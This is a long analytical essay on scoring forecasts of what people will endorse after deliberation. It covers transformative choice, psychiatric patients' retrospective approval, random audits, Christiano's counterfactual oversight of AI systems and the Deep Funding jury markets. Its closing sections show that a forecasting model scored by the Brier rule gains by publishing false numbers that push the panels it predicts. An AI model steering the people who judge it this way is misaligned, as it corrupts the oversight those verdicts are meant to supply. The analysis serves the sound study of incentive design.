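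The case for refusing has three premises: the wife made her promise to the young man, only the person who received a promise can release her from it, and a man who has lost the ideals the young man thought essential is, for this purpose, a different person. People usually resist the last premise, since nobody would excuse the older man from debts he took on when young on the same grounds. It also threatens the young man's own position, because if the two are different people, he was giving away another man's land.

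In Pettigrew's milder version, Fernando can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity, knowing that in retirement he would rather leave the money to his children. It is much less clear that the older Fernando is corrupt. Someone judging before the change will tend to count every departure from current values as a loss, even when the later self has learned something.

### Combining the selves, or restricting the change

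Pettigrew, who wrote the book while deciding whether to adopt, thinks neither self should automatically have the final say. In his short account, he treats himself as a collective of past, present and future selves. In his project description at the University of Bristol, he compares combining the selves' views to pooling climate scientists' judgments about future sea level, and he defines the person's overall utility as a weighted average of the selves' utilities.

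Suppose Ines rates life as a parent 5 out of 10 today and life without children 8. Her later self will rate parenthood 9 if she adopts, and will still rate the childless life 8 if she declines. If her later rating gets weight w and today's rating gets 1 − w, adopting is worth 5(1 − w) + 9w, or 5 + 4w, and declining is worth 8. Adopting is worth more only if w is above 0.75.

Whoever runs the forecast could interview Ines before and after, combine her answers using weights published in advance, and score everyone against the result. That rule would be clear, but a weight of 0.7 would resolve the question one way and 0.8 the other, and skill at forecasting can't establish which weight is right. Pettigrew spends the second half of his book on how to set the weights. It is also doubtful whether a 9 from one self means the same as a 9 from another.

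Another reply is to keep the later self as judge but count her verdict only if her values changed in an acceptable way. Coming to love a child by looking after it would be acceptable, but being brainwashed wouldn't. Elster suggested checking whether the change reverses when the options do. If the fox stopped wanting the grapes because he couldn't reach them, and wants them again when somebody brings him a ladder, he had only adapted. If he stopped because he ate some and found them sour, he has learned something, and the ladder makes no difference. This test can't be run on Ines, because she can't un-adopt a child to see whether her old preferences return. Anyone who wants to exclude certain changes has to list them before the forecasts come in, and deciding what to list is itself a value question.

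Pettigrew also considers requiring approval from both the earlier and the later self, though he doesn't think this solves the problem. It would block the nudge into parenthood and Deborah's early pregnancy, but it would also give the earlier self a veto, which looks wrong when that self is, for example, in the middle of a psychotic episode.

### What psychiatric patients say afterwards

Doctors sometimes admit psychiatric patients to hospital against their will, hoping the patients will later see the decision as right. The psychiatrist Alan Stone called this justification the "thank you" theory. Researchers have tested it by asking patients afterwards, which provides rare evidence of what people endorse after they have changed.

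*Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (1999) covers 433 voluntary and involuntary patients at two American hospitals. Interviewers spoke to them within two days of admission and reinterviewed 62% after discharge. Among 64 patients who had said at admission that they didn't need hospitalization, 33 (52%) later said that they had needed it. Only 5% of those who had accepted the need changed their minds. But patients felt just as coerced in retrospect as they had at the time, and there was little sign of gratitude. A forecast that patients will say they needed hospitalization would therefore resolve differently from a forecast that they will be glad they were made to go.

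For *Civil Commitment*, Edelsohn and Hiday (1990) telephoned people in North Carolina six months after their commitment hearings. By then, 54% thought they should have been in hospital, compared with 35% who remembered thinking so at the time.

The psychiatrist Stefan Priebe and colleagues ran two larger follow-ups. In 11 European countries they asked involuntary patients, "Today, do you find it right or wrong that you were admitted to hospital?" Patients answered on a scale from 0 to 10, and anything above 5 counted as "right". By that measure, 55% approved after one month and 63% after three. The three-month figure ranged from 46% at the Swedish site to 86% at the Italian one. About one patient in nine chose exactly 5 and so counted as disapproving. Excluding these patients would raise the 63% to about 71%. In the other study, at 22 English hospitals, only 40% of patients thought after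 a year that their admission had been justified.

The final column below gives the lowest and highest figures possible if everyone whom the researchers missed had disapproved or approved.

| Patients | Answered | Approved | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina, six months after the hearing | 187 of 1,226 | 54% | 8–93% |
| Two US hospitals, those who first denied needing admission | 64 of about 104 | 52% | 32–70% |
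| 11 European countries, after three months | 1,497 of 4,651 | 63% | 20–88% |
| England, after one year | 396 of 1,570 | 40% | 10–85% |

The true figures are unlikely to be near either extreme, but some evidence suggests that missing patients make approval look too high. Beck and Golowka (1988) re-interviewed 60 of 104 patients for *A study of enforced treatment in relation to Stone's "thank you" theory*, and patients with good outcomes were more likely to be re-interviewed. According to *Endorsement of personal benefit of outpatient commitment* (2003), people under compulsory treatment in the community were about twice as likely to see a benefit if their treatment had gone well. Priebe and colleagues suspected that their 40% would have been even lower if everyone had been included. However, at the two American hospitals, the patients whom interviewers traced had started with much the same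 beliefs as those they lost. This is somewhat reassuring, but patients who start out alike can still change their minds at different rates.

Scoring only the patients who answered rewards forecasts that fit those patients, even if they are wrong about the whole group. Suppose, for illustration, that only 20% of the English patients without a one-year interview would have approved. The share among all 1,570 would then be about 25%. A forecaster who gave each patient a 0.25 chance of approving would be right about the whole group, but would expect a score of 0.2625 on the patients who answered. One who gave 0.40 would expect 0.24, which is better because lower scores are better. If everyone had answered, the first would have scored 0.1875 and the second 0.21.

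The judge's condition also matters. Researchers at the Maudsley Hospital in London tested whether patients had the mental capacity to decide about treatment, both at admission and about a month later. Of 35 who had regained capacity, 29 (83%) said the doctors had made the right decisions for them. Of 49 who answered without having regained it, 20 (41%) said the same. It seems reasonable to give the recovered patients' verdicts more weight, but a rule that counts only those verdicts leaves out many patients who have the best grounds for complaint because the treatment failed them.

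Treatment itself also affects the verdict. In data from ten European countries, *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* reports approval from 57.7% of patients who had received forced medication and 64.6% of those who had not.

Approval doesn't always grow with time. Another group of researchers re-interviewed 68 involuntary patients a year after discharge and found that the share who thought their admission had been necessary had fallen from 72% to 60%. A question about later endorsement therefore needs to specify a date. It may also need more than two possible answers. Katsakou and colleagues interviewed ambivalent patients who thought that hospital had averted harm but that a shorter, voluntary stay might have done the same. It isn't clear whether a forecast about these patients' endorsement should resolve as 1 or 0.

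### An idealized adviser

If each actual self is partial, perhaps a fully informed version of Ines could judge between them. Such an adviser would know what both lives are like and reason without mistakes. Carlsmith's worry that there are many ways to idealize a person applies here, and two other philosophers doubted that even one such adviser could make the judgment.

David Sobel assumes that full information includes knowing what each life is like from the inside, but some lives are available only to people who don't know about the others. Part of what it is like to be a certain kind of Amish person is having no idea what the rest of society offers, and an adviser who has sampled every life can't experience that. If she lived the lives one after another, each would affect how she experienced the next. If she forgot each life before starting another, she would still have to remember them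 all at the end to compare them, and the memories would affect one another. Sobel also worries that she might look down on the real person's limited existence, much as we might dread living with severe brain damage.

Connie Rosati's objection concerns the adviser's temperament. People appreciate a life through their own temperament, which makes some things vivid to them and leaves others flat. An adviser who could fully appreciate every possible life would need a very different temperament from Ines's, or perhaps no particular temperament. Ines could then fairly ask why such a different person's preferences should matter to her.

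The best reply to Rosati's objection is to require less of the adviser. Ines has two lives to compare, and an adviser who knows a good deal about both could help her without knowing everything about all lives. On Railton's version, the adviser says what she would want Ines to want, so she needn't share Ines's tastes. This answers part of the objection, but someone must still decide which of Ines's traits are errors. Pettigrew describes a saver who won't raise his monthly pension contribution from £140 to £200 because he cares little about his future self. Some theorists would remove that attitude as irrational before consulting the ideal saver, and others would leave it alone, so they could reach opposite verdicts.

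The more practical trouble is that nobody can interview her, so any score has to come from a stand-in.

### Other people and simulations

A panel can meet before Ines decides, and its verdict doesn't depend on what she chooses. It can also notice when she is fooling herself. But its members bring their own values, so choosing them reopens the dispute over whose judgment should count. Panellists with children have been through the same change that made the later Ines a suspect judge, and those without children don't know what she would be getting into.

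Doctors already rely on other people when patients can't answer. *Spontaneous intracerebral hemorrhage* describes patients who had surgery for bleeding in the brain. All 27 patients who could answer for themselves said they would consent to it again, as did 25 of the 31 relatives and others who answered on a patient's behalf. The two groups were speaking for different patients, so the difference doesn't show that relatives judge more harshly.

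Simulating Ines has one large advantage, because someone could simulate her both with and without a child and interview both versions. She would also always be available for follow-up. However, her verdict is only as reliable as the model used to simulate her, and the simulated citizens that Jang and colleagues built ended up close to the model's own leaning. If the same model produces both the forecast and the verdict, a good score shows only that its two outputs match. Even a perfect simulation would not settle whose judgment should count, because the simulated parent and non-parent would disagree just as the real ones would.

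*Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* offers evidence on whether people would accept any of these outside judges. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe surveyed about 1,000 online workers in the United States, who rated how much they agreed that each of seven mechanisms leads to good social policy. The mechanisms included "thinking really long about the issue," a debate between well-intentioned experts who disagree, democracy, and the agreement of friends and family. Respondents also rated the mechanisms for a future society whose members are far cleverer than anyone today, better educated than professors, and determined to find the best solution.

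Support rose in the idealized future and fell when the question stipulated that the mechanism would contradict the respondent's own view. Even when the stipulated contradiction was with their view on abortion, respondents on average favoured six of the seven mechanisms, all but friends and family. They seem quite willing to defer, especially as more than 80% thought they were unlikely to change their own moral beliefs in the next ten years.

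The survey is weaker evidence than it looks. The sample wasn't nationally representative, people tend to agree with survey statements, and most respondents expected the mechanisms to move towards their own view. In a follow-up, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe found that changing the wording made little difference, but support weakened when they specified that the decision-makers held different moral or political views from the respondent. Support was much lower when benevolent AIs replaced the wise humans. The questions were also about social policy, and someone who would let a long public debate settle the law on abortion might still refuse to let it settle whether she should have a child.

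### Reporting one probability for each judge

If the judges differ, the forecaster should name them and give a probability for each. For Ines, the report might look like this.

| Judge of "adopting is right for Ines" | Probability of endorsing | How it could resolve |
|---|---|---|
| Ines five years after adopting | 0.95 | Interview, if she adopts |
| Ines five years after declining, equally informed | 0.10 | Interview, if she declines |
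| Ines today, told how she would change | 0.30 | Interview now |
| A panel of 25 adults, 12 of them parents | 0.60 | Convene it |
| A simulation of Ines as a parent, on a named model | 0.85 | Run it |
| A fully informed Ines | 0.65 | Never |

Each line that resolves gets its own Brier score. If Ines adopts and approves, the first line scores 0.0025. If she declines and disapproves of adopting, the second scores 0.01. The single forecast of 0.8 scored 0.04 and 0.64 in the same two cases. The format suits both the defining reading, on which each line is a separate question with its own answer, and the measuring reading, on which the judges are instruments of different quality.

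Sometimes a decision-maker wants one number, which requires a weight for each judge. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the first three lines of the table give 0.565, while weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.80. The forecaster should say what the weights mean. If they are his probabilities for who will resolve the question, he can be right or wrong about them, and the organisers could remove the uncertainty by naming the judge. If they express how much authority each judge deserves, they are a moral view, and two forecasters who agree on every line of the table can still disagree about them. Whoever asked for the forecast should set weights of this second kind, preferably before seeing the probabilities.

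Reporting how likely the judges are to agree also helps. If the first two probabilities are right, the chance that both later Ineses would endorse adopting is between 0.05 and 0.10, however closely their verdicts are linked. The chance that each would approve of her own choice and reject the other's is at least 0.85. Ines learns more from these figures than from a single 0.8, although she will become only one of the two women and nobody can check the other's answer.

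## Auditing a random few forecasts with real deliberation

Nobody can interview the Ines who chose the other life, but the city could convene a panel on any of its 1,000 proposals. It can afford only 20 panels. If it picks the 20 proposals at random after the forecasts are in, the model that made the forecasts has an incentive to forecast all 1,000 carefully. An audit is a run of the full resolution procedure on a forecast picked this way, and the audit rate is the share of forecasts the city audits, here 2%.

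### How the payment works

The model submits all its forecasts and the city locks them. The city then draws 20 by a method that nobody can predict or influence, such as a public lottery. It convenes a panel for each one, hides the forecasts from the panellists, and records how they vote. Each audited forecast earns its score divided by the audit rate, and the other 980 earn nothing.

Because lower Brier scores are better, let the payment on a fully resolved question be 1 minus the Brier score, or 1 − (p − y)². If the city audits each question with probability 2%, it pays fifty times that amount on audited questions and nothing on the rest. A forecaster who reports 0.7 therefore earns 45.5 if an audit panel endorses the proposal, 25.5 if the panel rejects it, and nothing if there is no audit.

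Write a for the audit rate and q for the forecaster's belief that a panel would endorse the proposal. If the draw is independent of both the report and the verdict, her expected payment is

a × [1 − (p − q)² − q(1 − q)] ÷ a + (1 − a) × 0 = 1 − (p − q)² − q(1 − q).

The audit rate cancels out, so the forecaster expects to earn the same amount as if the city had convened a panel on every proposal, and she still does best by reporting p = q. Her payment doesn't depend on other forecasters' reports, so honesty is a dominant strategy at any audit rate above zero.

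Dividing by the audit rate preserves the forecaster's incentive to do research, though honesty would be optimal even without it. Imagine a forecaster who would say 0.5 without research, and who expects research to move her to either 0.7 or 0.3. If every forecast were resolved, research would raise her expected score from 0.75 to 0.79 per forecast. The division keeps that gain at 0.04 under random audits. Without it, the gain falls to 0.0008, which gives her little reason to do the research.

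### Why the draw has to be random

A city might prefer to audit the forecasts that look most contested. Suppose it audits 4% of forecasts between 0.4 and 0.6 and 1% of the rest, but divides every score by 0.02. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 then expects a score of about 0.40 if she reports 0.7 and 1.56 if she reports 0.6, because reporting 0.6 makes her four times as likely to be audited and receive a score.

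The city can fix this by dividing each score by the audit rate that applied to that forecast, which makes the two reports worth 0.79 and 0.78 again. It can audit contested forecasts more often, as long as it publishes the rates in advance and gives every forecast some chance of selection.

It is harder to fix a draw that depends on the verdict. Perhaps officials convene panels where residents have petitioned for one, and residents petition more often for popular proposals. If the chance of an audit is 3% when a panel would endorse and 1% when it would reject, then among audited proposals that started at 0.7, the share endorsed is

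(0.7 × 0.03) ÷ (0.7 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.01) = 0.875.

The forecaster should report 0.875, since she is paid only for audited forecasts. Her reports would then be too high for the 980 proposals that never reach a panel, and those are the proposals the city needs forecasts for. The city can't correct for this by dividing by the audit rate, because that rate depends on verdicts nobody has seen.

### What auditing costs in noise

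If every forecast resolves, a forecaster who correctly believes and reports 0.7 earns an average of 0.79, with a variance of 0.034. At a 2% audit rate, the average is the same but the variance is about 32. The last column of the table shows how many forecasts the city would need to collect to get 84 audits, a number explained below.

| Audit rate | Paid if audited and endorsed | Paid if audited and rejected | Variance | Forecasts needed for 84 audits |
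|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.034 | 84 |
| 10% | 9.10 | 5.10 | 5.95 | 840 |
| 2% | 45.50 | 25.50 | 32.3 | 4,200 |
| 0.001% | 91,000 | 51,000 | about 65,800 | 8.4 million |

Most of the variance in pay comes from whether a forecast is audited at all. The city can remove much of it by drawing exactly 20 forecasts to audit instead of deciding at random for each one separately. Over 1,000 forecasts like this one, total pay averages 790 either way, but if the panels' verdicts are independent, drawing exactly 20 lowers its standard deviation from about 180 to about 41.

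The city could also pay a flat 0.79 for every forecast and use audits only to adjust that payment. For each audited forecast, it would subtract 0.79 from the actual score, divide the result by the audit rate, and add that to the payment. This cuts the variance of a single payment from 32 to 1.7 without changing the best report. But a forecaster who honestly says 0.7 would owe the city about 13 whenever an audit panel votes no, so forecasters would have to put down deposits.

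People who dislike risk have a further reason to misreport. A report of 0.5 earns the same whichever way the panel votes, so they will move their reports towards it. Paying forecasters in lottery tickets removes this incentive. An audited forecast wins a fixed prize with probability 1 − (p − y)², where p is the report and y is the panel's verdict, so anyone who wants the prize has the best chance of winning if she reports honestly.

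None of these tricks helps the city find out which forecaster is better, because that depends on the number of verdicts. Imagine that panels endorse 70% of proposals, and that one forecaster correctly says 0.7 every time while another always says 0.5. On each audit, the first forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.16 if the panel endorses and worse by 0.24 if it rejects. Her average lead is 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.183 per audit. For the expected lead to equal two standard errors, the city needs

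n = (2 × 0.183 ÷ 0.04)² ≈ 84 audits.

With 20 panels, her expected lead is about one standard error. The forecaster who always says 0.5 beats her about 11% of the time and ties another 11%. With 84 audits, she would be two standard errors ahead only about half the time. Separating 0.7 from 0.6 by the same standard takes 336 audits.

So 20 audits are enough to give forecasters an incentive to be honest, but too few for the city to learn which forecasters to trust. Several cities that use the same model could pool their audits. One city could also buy more verdicts by running one-day panels instead of two-weekend ones, but its forecasts would then be about what residents endorse after a day of deliberation.

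### Christiano's human in the counterfactual loop

Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* reproduces an essay in which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed random consultation as a way to supervise AI systems. Whenever a system needs human feedback, it tosses a coin that comes up heads perhaps 0.001% of the time, and it consults a person only on heads. Either way, it predicts what the person would eventually say if the coin came up heads, and acts on that prediction.

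One person could supervise a warehouse of machines by carefully reviewing a few randomly chosen decisions a day. The system can act in seconds while the reviewer takes hours, because her answer can arrive long after the decision. Christiano suggested replacing the reviewer with a democracy, since the process leaves time for a vote.

He gave two reasons to keep some chance of consultation. People who are never consulted forget how to do the job, and a weak system needs real answers to learn from. A strong predictor might need very few. For example, someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can infer that the speaker would object to dropping them, without seeing it happen.

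Christiano argued that with a good predictor, every failure is either a prediction error or a mistake the human supervisor would also have made. He also suggested recording the circumstances of some decisions and comparing how well an AI and a person predict the outcome of a long deliberation about them. If the AI does better, the objection to letting it decide becomes much weaker. But he thought the scheme did little to change the risk of a system cutting the human out altogether.

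Christiano's companion essay on Arbital, *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, connects the idea to ordinary machine learning. Developers usually train a system on labelled examples and then release it into a world that may look different. If they instead label a random subset of the cases it meets in use, choosing them after it has acted, the labelled cases can't differ systematically from the rest, so a system that does well on them must also do well on the others. Christiano thought this was usually overkill, but that it was useful to know that a nearly perfect solution exists and takes fairly few resources.

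The guarantee is about typical performance, so the audits can miss rare disasters. If a model is badly wrong about 10 of the city's 1,000 proposals, 20 random audits will miss all 10 about 82% of the time.

### An early attempt to predict slow judgments

Christiano's scheme depends on a system that can predict careful judgments from a small number of examples. In 2018, Evans and colleagues set out to test whether machine learning could do this, using two tasks.

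In the first, 619 volunteers judged comparisons such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They gave a probability within 15 seconds and could revise it over the next minute, then again over three more minutes. In the second, 594 volunteers judged statements by American politicians and journalists. They could use a search engine, and the final stage lasted up to six minutes. The algorithms had to predict the last probability each person gave.

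Always predicting 50% gave a mean squared error of 0.138 on the first task and 0.137 on the second. The best algorithm scored 0.098 and 0.123. When the researchers hid about 97% of the slow judgments during training, which is close to the city's situation, the lowest errors rose only to 0.112 and 0.127. The algorithms kept about two-thirds of their improvement over always predicting 50%, because they could use the quick judgments in place of the missing slow ones.

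Unfortunately, the most accurate algorithm without hidden answers ignored both the question's text and the person's identity. It relied on other people's answers to the same question, so it couldn't have predicted a verdict on a question nobody had answered.

The researchers also tried predicting that everyone would give the correct answer with complete confidence. This scored 0.216 and 0.242, far worse than always predicting 50%. Assuming that people will be certain of the truth is a poor way to predict their answers when they are unsure of it, and a forecaster who is certain that fish suffering matters could make the same mistake when predicting a panel's answers.

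Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground. They found that slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than they had hoped, and they couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds of participants were equally skilled. Another task came closest to a value question by asking researchers how useful particular papers were for their own work, but it attracted too few volunteers. Ought's project page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, lists the app that collected the data as discontinued.

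Language models have since removed one obstacle, because they can read the questions. The small gap between fast and slow judgments would still be a problem. If the city's panels mostly vote as a quick survey would have predicted, audits can't distinguish a forecaster who understands how reflection changes judgments from one who just reads the polls.

### Distilled human judgment and Deep Funding

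Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has promoted a related scheme called distilled human judgment. It works as if a teacher had 1,000 essays but time to mark only 100. Several AI models would mark all of them, and the marks from the model that came closest to the teacher's on the 100 would be used for the other 900. Picking a single winner means that a bold guesser can beat an honest forecaster, as with the city's winner-takes-all contract.

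Deep Funding applies Buterin's idea to grants for the open-source software that Ethereum relies on. Expert jurors compare two projects at a time, saying which is more valuable to Ethereum and by what factor. A formula converts all their answers into weights that add up to 1. Forecasters predict these weights, which are the projects' shares of the money.

*Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, a status update from the organisers, describes a trial of two methods on 45 projects in late 2025. One was a modelling contest with 30 entries, and the funds were divided according to the winner's predictions. The other was a prediction market, where traders bet more than $10,000 on their forecasts. Of ten model builders who received a subsidy to trade, five made a profit and three lost a little. The organisers took this as good news, but some traders can profit at others' expense without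 prices moving closer to the jurors' weights.

Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, in *Deep Funding*, explain how the market is supposed to work. Each project has a token that will pay out its weight according to the jury. If the true weight of project j is w and the jury's estimate is ŵ, then

E[ŵ] = w + b,

where b is the jurors' expected bias. Traders who know both w and b will buy or sell until the price equals w + b. But if the organisers keep the jurors' identities secret until trading ends, they argue, traders can't know the bias and the price will settle at w. The market would then filter out the jurors' mistakes.

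A separate market covers originality, which is how much of a project's credit belongs to its own developers rather than to the software it builds on. The jury evaluates only some projects. Traders use a special currency that is worth something only if the jury evaluates that project, so the chance of an evaluation drops out of the price, much as the audit rate drops out of the city's payment. Yeung and colleagues point out that this works if the jury selects projects at random and traders don't know the selection in advance. They compare traders to students who have to revise every topic because any of them could come up in the exam.

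### What the jurors' answers looked like

Allan Niemerg, who built a new jury app for the project, analysed the trial data in *Lessons from Building Verdict*. About 45 jurors had made roughly 650 comparisons in nine months. They disagreed about which of two projects was more valuable 40% of the time, while random answers would have produced 50%. In the jurors' median answer, one project was 5 times as valuable as the other, but in the set of weights that best fitted all the answers, the median ratio was only 1.8.

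*deepfunding jury analysis* (2025), which covers 611 judgments from 51 jurors, found 89% agreement on pairs of very different projects and 63% on pairs of similar ones. Jurors who thought for longer didn't make better decisions. This counts slightly against the idea that more deliberation produces a better verdict, although a juror alone with an app is very different from a two-weekend panel.

With so little data, one person can change the result. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, a contestant calculated how much the weights changed when each juror was left out. Removing one juror's 17 comparisons, 4.2% of the data, changed the weights by an average of 34%. Removing any other juror changed them by no more than about 5%. Niemerg describes a juror who rated Solidity, a programming language, as 999 times more valuable than a tool called Remix. After the formula combined this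 rating with everyone else's answers, Solidity received about a quarter of the funding. The juror couldn't foresee this because the app didn't show the consequences of an answer.

The choice of formula matters too. A participant's critique, also titled *Deep Funding*, reports that one project received a weight of 30% in the pilot, more than the jurors found reasonable. Yeung and colleagues planned to use one formula for the market and another for the modelling contest, so a forecaster in each could predict the same jurors' answers equally well and still need to give different numbers.

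### Where the GG24 round stands

The next round, GG24, part of a series run by the grants organisation Gitcoin, has $350,000 to divide among 98 projects and the software they build on. The winning model from the trial helped determine which projects could take part and set the market's opening prices.

Niemerg's new app gave jurors short descriptions of each project, which they liked, and let them skip comparisons. Still, after about three months only around 20 people had completed the whole process. Niemerg concluded that the main obstacle was motivation. The best answers came from sessions between an organiser and a software maintainer, which are slow to arrange. Niemerg recommended that a project get no money until somebody connected with it has completed an evaluation.

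In their update, the organisers reported about 500 evaluations from 50 people, including partial contributions. About 200 of these compare the main projects with one another, so each project appears in about four comparisons on average, down from roughly 30 in the trial. Trades totalled only $1,500. The organisers planned to publish the evaluations and settle the market after the following round, GG25, so the update doesn't include a final allocation or a test of whether trading improved on the opening prices.

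Settlement also involves a three-person committee, including one of the round's operators, that accepts only the judgments it thinks have strong rationales. A careful trader therefore has to predict which judgments the committee will accept as well as the jurors' opinions.

### How Deep Funding departs from random audits

The argument about students and exams requires random selection, but Yeung and colleagues also propose sending a project to the jury when its price is volatile or when somebody pays for an evaluation. Traders could then influence which forecasts get checked, because their trades can make a price volatile. A project's supporters will pay for an evaluation mainly when they expect the jury to be generous, which is the same problem as with the residents' petitions. The designers see paid evaluations as a deterrent against manipulation and expect them to be rare. Using volatility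 to set a published audit probability, and dividing each audited forecast's score by that probability, would keep most of the deterrent without giving up the guarantee.

Gitcoin's rules for the round also let an evaluator override the market price when volatility is high or manipulation is suspected. This may well protect the grants, but it isn't the kind of audit that makes honesty optimal.

Forecasters who discover which answers count can tune their forecasts to those answers, as one did in the modelling contest for GG24. Contestants had to divide the credit for 83 projects among the software each one used. One contestant, Ash, worked out that the public leaderboard scored only three of the projects. Shortly before the deadline, the organisers released the jury's weights for those three. Ash then wrote detailed prompts telling a language model why particular components mattered to the three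 projects, with approximate weights for some, and cut the leaderboard error from 0.36 to 0.075. Two of Ash's entries treated the other 80 projects differently but received identical public scores. Another contestant, James, who had held first place for several days with 0.164, complained that anyone could now get a perfect score.

### Forecasting the jurors' habits

Hiding the jurors' names doesn't remove their bias from the price. A trader who doesn't know the bias will still trade until the price equals w plus the bias she expects. If she thinks jurors generally overrate famous projects by one percentage point, a famous project whose true weight is 3% will trade at 4%, whoever the jurors are. Secrecy stops traders from pricing in the biases of individual jurors, but they can still price in biases they expect jurors to share. The price equals w only if traders expect the biases to cancel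 out for that project.

Traders had plenty of material for such guesses, including more than 600 published comparisons from the trial. Ash's prompts included several rules about how jurors think, such as giving less credit to components made by the same organisation as the main project or by companies with venture funding. These rules may be sensible judgments about who needs a grant or prejudices, but a forecaster earns the same for predicting either.

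The AI suggestions in the jury app are a more serious complication. When jurors compared two main projects, the app showed them which one an AI model would choose, by what factor, and why. When maintainers divided credit among the components of their own software, the app filled in AI-generated weights and asked them to correct whatever looked wrong. Maintainers typically changed perhaps four to seven entries. Niemerg used the same AI-generated weights to set the opening prices in the market for those components.

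At least two contestants used the AI's suggested values in their predictions. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, Anas guessed that most jurors would edit only a few of these values, so Anas used them as the starting point. Blending in other public signals reduced the error by only about 12%. In another contestant's model, a component's rank in the AI's suggestions accounted for 60% of the predictive gain.

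This doesn't prove that the suggestions swayed anyone. Several maintainers said the AI had correctly identified the three to five most important components in nearly every case, so jurors may have left its numbers alone because they agreed with them. The organisers could find out by giving half the jurors a blank form. Until they do, a trader who copies the AI's weights could earn a good score for predicting the jurors, even if the jurors had mostly copied those weights too.

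Even if the draw were perfectly random, audits would reward forecasters for honestly predicting the verdict of whatever procedure the city uses, including its briefing, its voting rule and any advice on the screen. If the city's panellists saw a model's opinion of the fish proposal before they voted, an honest forecaster would have to predict how many of them would follow it.

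## Published forecasts that change the deliberation they predict

Suppose the city prints the model's forecast on the first page of the fish panel's briefing. If reading the forecast changes the panel's chance of endorsing the proposal, the forecast is performative, and the model has to account for that effect in its prediction.

Write f(p) for the chance that the panel endorses the proposal after reading the number p. The published number is accurate only if f(p) = p, and a p with this property is a fixed point. As an invented example, let

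f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.

If a city publishes its forecast of whether a panel will endorse a proposal, the forecast can change the panel's decision. In this example, the panel endorses the proposal 30% of the time after reading a forecast of 0 and 80% of the time after reading a forecast of 1. If the chance of endorsement rises linearly between these, a forecast of p produces a chance of 0.3 + 0.5p. The only forecast that matches the resulting chance is p = 0.6. If the city publishes 0.7 instead, the true chance becomes 0.65.

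Some panels have no fixed point. For example, residents who resent being predicted might endorse with probability 0.8 if the printed number is 0.5 or less and 0.2 if it is higher, so every number the city could print would be wrong. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible for this kind of reason. In 1954, Herbert Simon proved that accurate forecasts can exist even when they influence the outcome, as did Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani. Their argument works only if f has no jumps, because an unbroken curve from one side of the square to the other must cross the diagonal where f(p) = p.

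### Why the Brier score rewards a false report

In the expected Brier score, (p − q)² + q(1 − q), the probability q is now f(p), so the report changes both terms instead of only the first. The expected score is

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)) = p² + f(p)(1 − 2p)

= p² + (0.3 + 0.5p)(1 − 2p)

= 0.3 − 0.1p.

The expected score is lowest at p = 1, so the best report is 1. The honest report of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.24. Reporting 1 raises the true chance to 0.8 and improves the expected score to 0.20. The false report adds 0.04 to the score for inaccuracy, but it also lowers the score by 0.08 because a vote that goes one way 80% of the time is easier to predict than one that goes that way 60% of the time.

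The forecaster can do this without caring about fish. If the panel were a little less sympathetic, with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the expected Brier score would be 0.2 + 0.1p, so the best report would be 0. A model trained on this score would therefore push panels towards whichever verdict was already more likely.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studied an earlier model in which the probability drifts from a starting value towards the forecast. If it starts at 0.6 and drifts halfway, a forecast of p produces a probability of 0.3 + 0.5p. Chan proved that no strictly proper scoring rule makes the starting value the best report, unless that value is 0.5, 0 or 1. Chan proposed investigating experts and fining them for misreporting. In the fish example, a fine equal to the squared distance between the report and 0.6 would lower the best report from 1 to 0.65, and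 a fine ten times as large would lower it to 0.605. But whoever sets this fine must already have a good idea of the right answer. Chan also doubts that fining an algorithm would be useful.

### How far wrong the best report can be

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, put limits on the error. For the Brier score and a yes-or-no question, their result follows from a line of calculus. If the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, the slope of the expected score there must be zero, which gives

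p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − 0.5),

where f′(p), the slope of f, measures how strongly the panel reacts to a small change in the printed number. The best report is therefore honest only if the panel doesn't react at that point or the report happens to be 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for a broad class of randomly drawn reactions, the best report almost never coincides with a fixed point, except possibly when it is completely certain.

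If the slope never exceeds L in absolute value, the error is at most L times the report's distance from 0.5, and so at most L/2. In the fish example, the limit is 0.25 and the actual error is 0.20. The table gives results for other panels whose reaction is a straight line with its fixed point at 0.6.

| Slope of f | Best report | Chance after publication | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.613 | 0.601 | 0.011 |
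| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.613 | 0.038 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The error shrinks in the last row because a very suggestible panel makes almost any forecast come true. The smaller error is hardly reassuring, because the forecaster has moved the chance of endorsement from 0.6 to 0.92. Oesterheld and colleagues also bound the distance between the best report and the fixed point, but the bound becomes useless as the slope approaches 1. For any strictly proper rule, they construct panels whose only fixed point is near one end of the scale and whose best report is near the other.

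They also simulated questions with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen reactions. Across 948 cases, the straight-line distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10. These are toy reactions, so the city can't use them to estimate how steep f would be for a real panel.

### Better scoring rules for two outcomes, but not for three

The Brier score is only one proper rule, and the city could look for another that leaves less room for steering. For a yes-or-no question, it can make the error as small as it likes. Every smooth proper rule has a function g(p) that describes how much an extra bit of probability of endorsement is worth to a forecaster who has reported p. The best report then satisfies

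p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p) ÷ g′(p).

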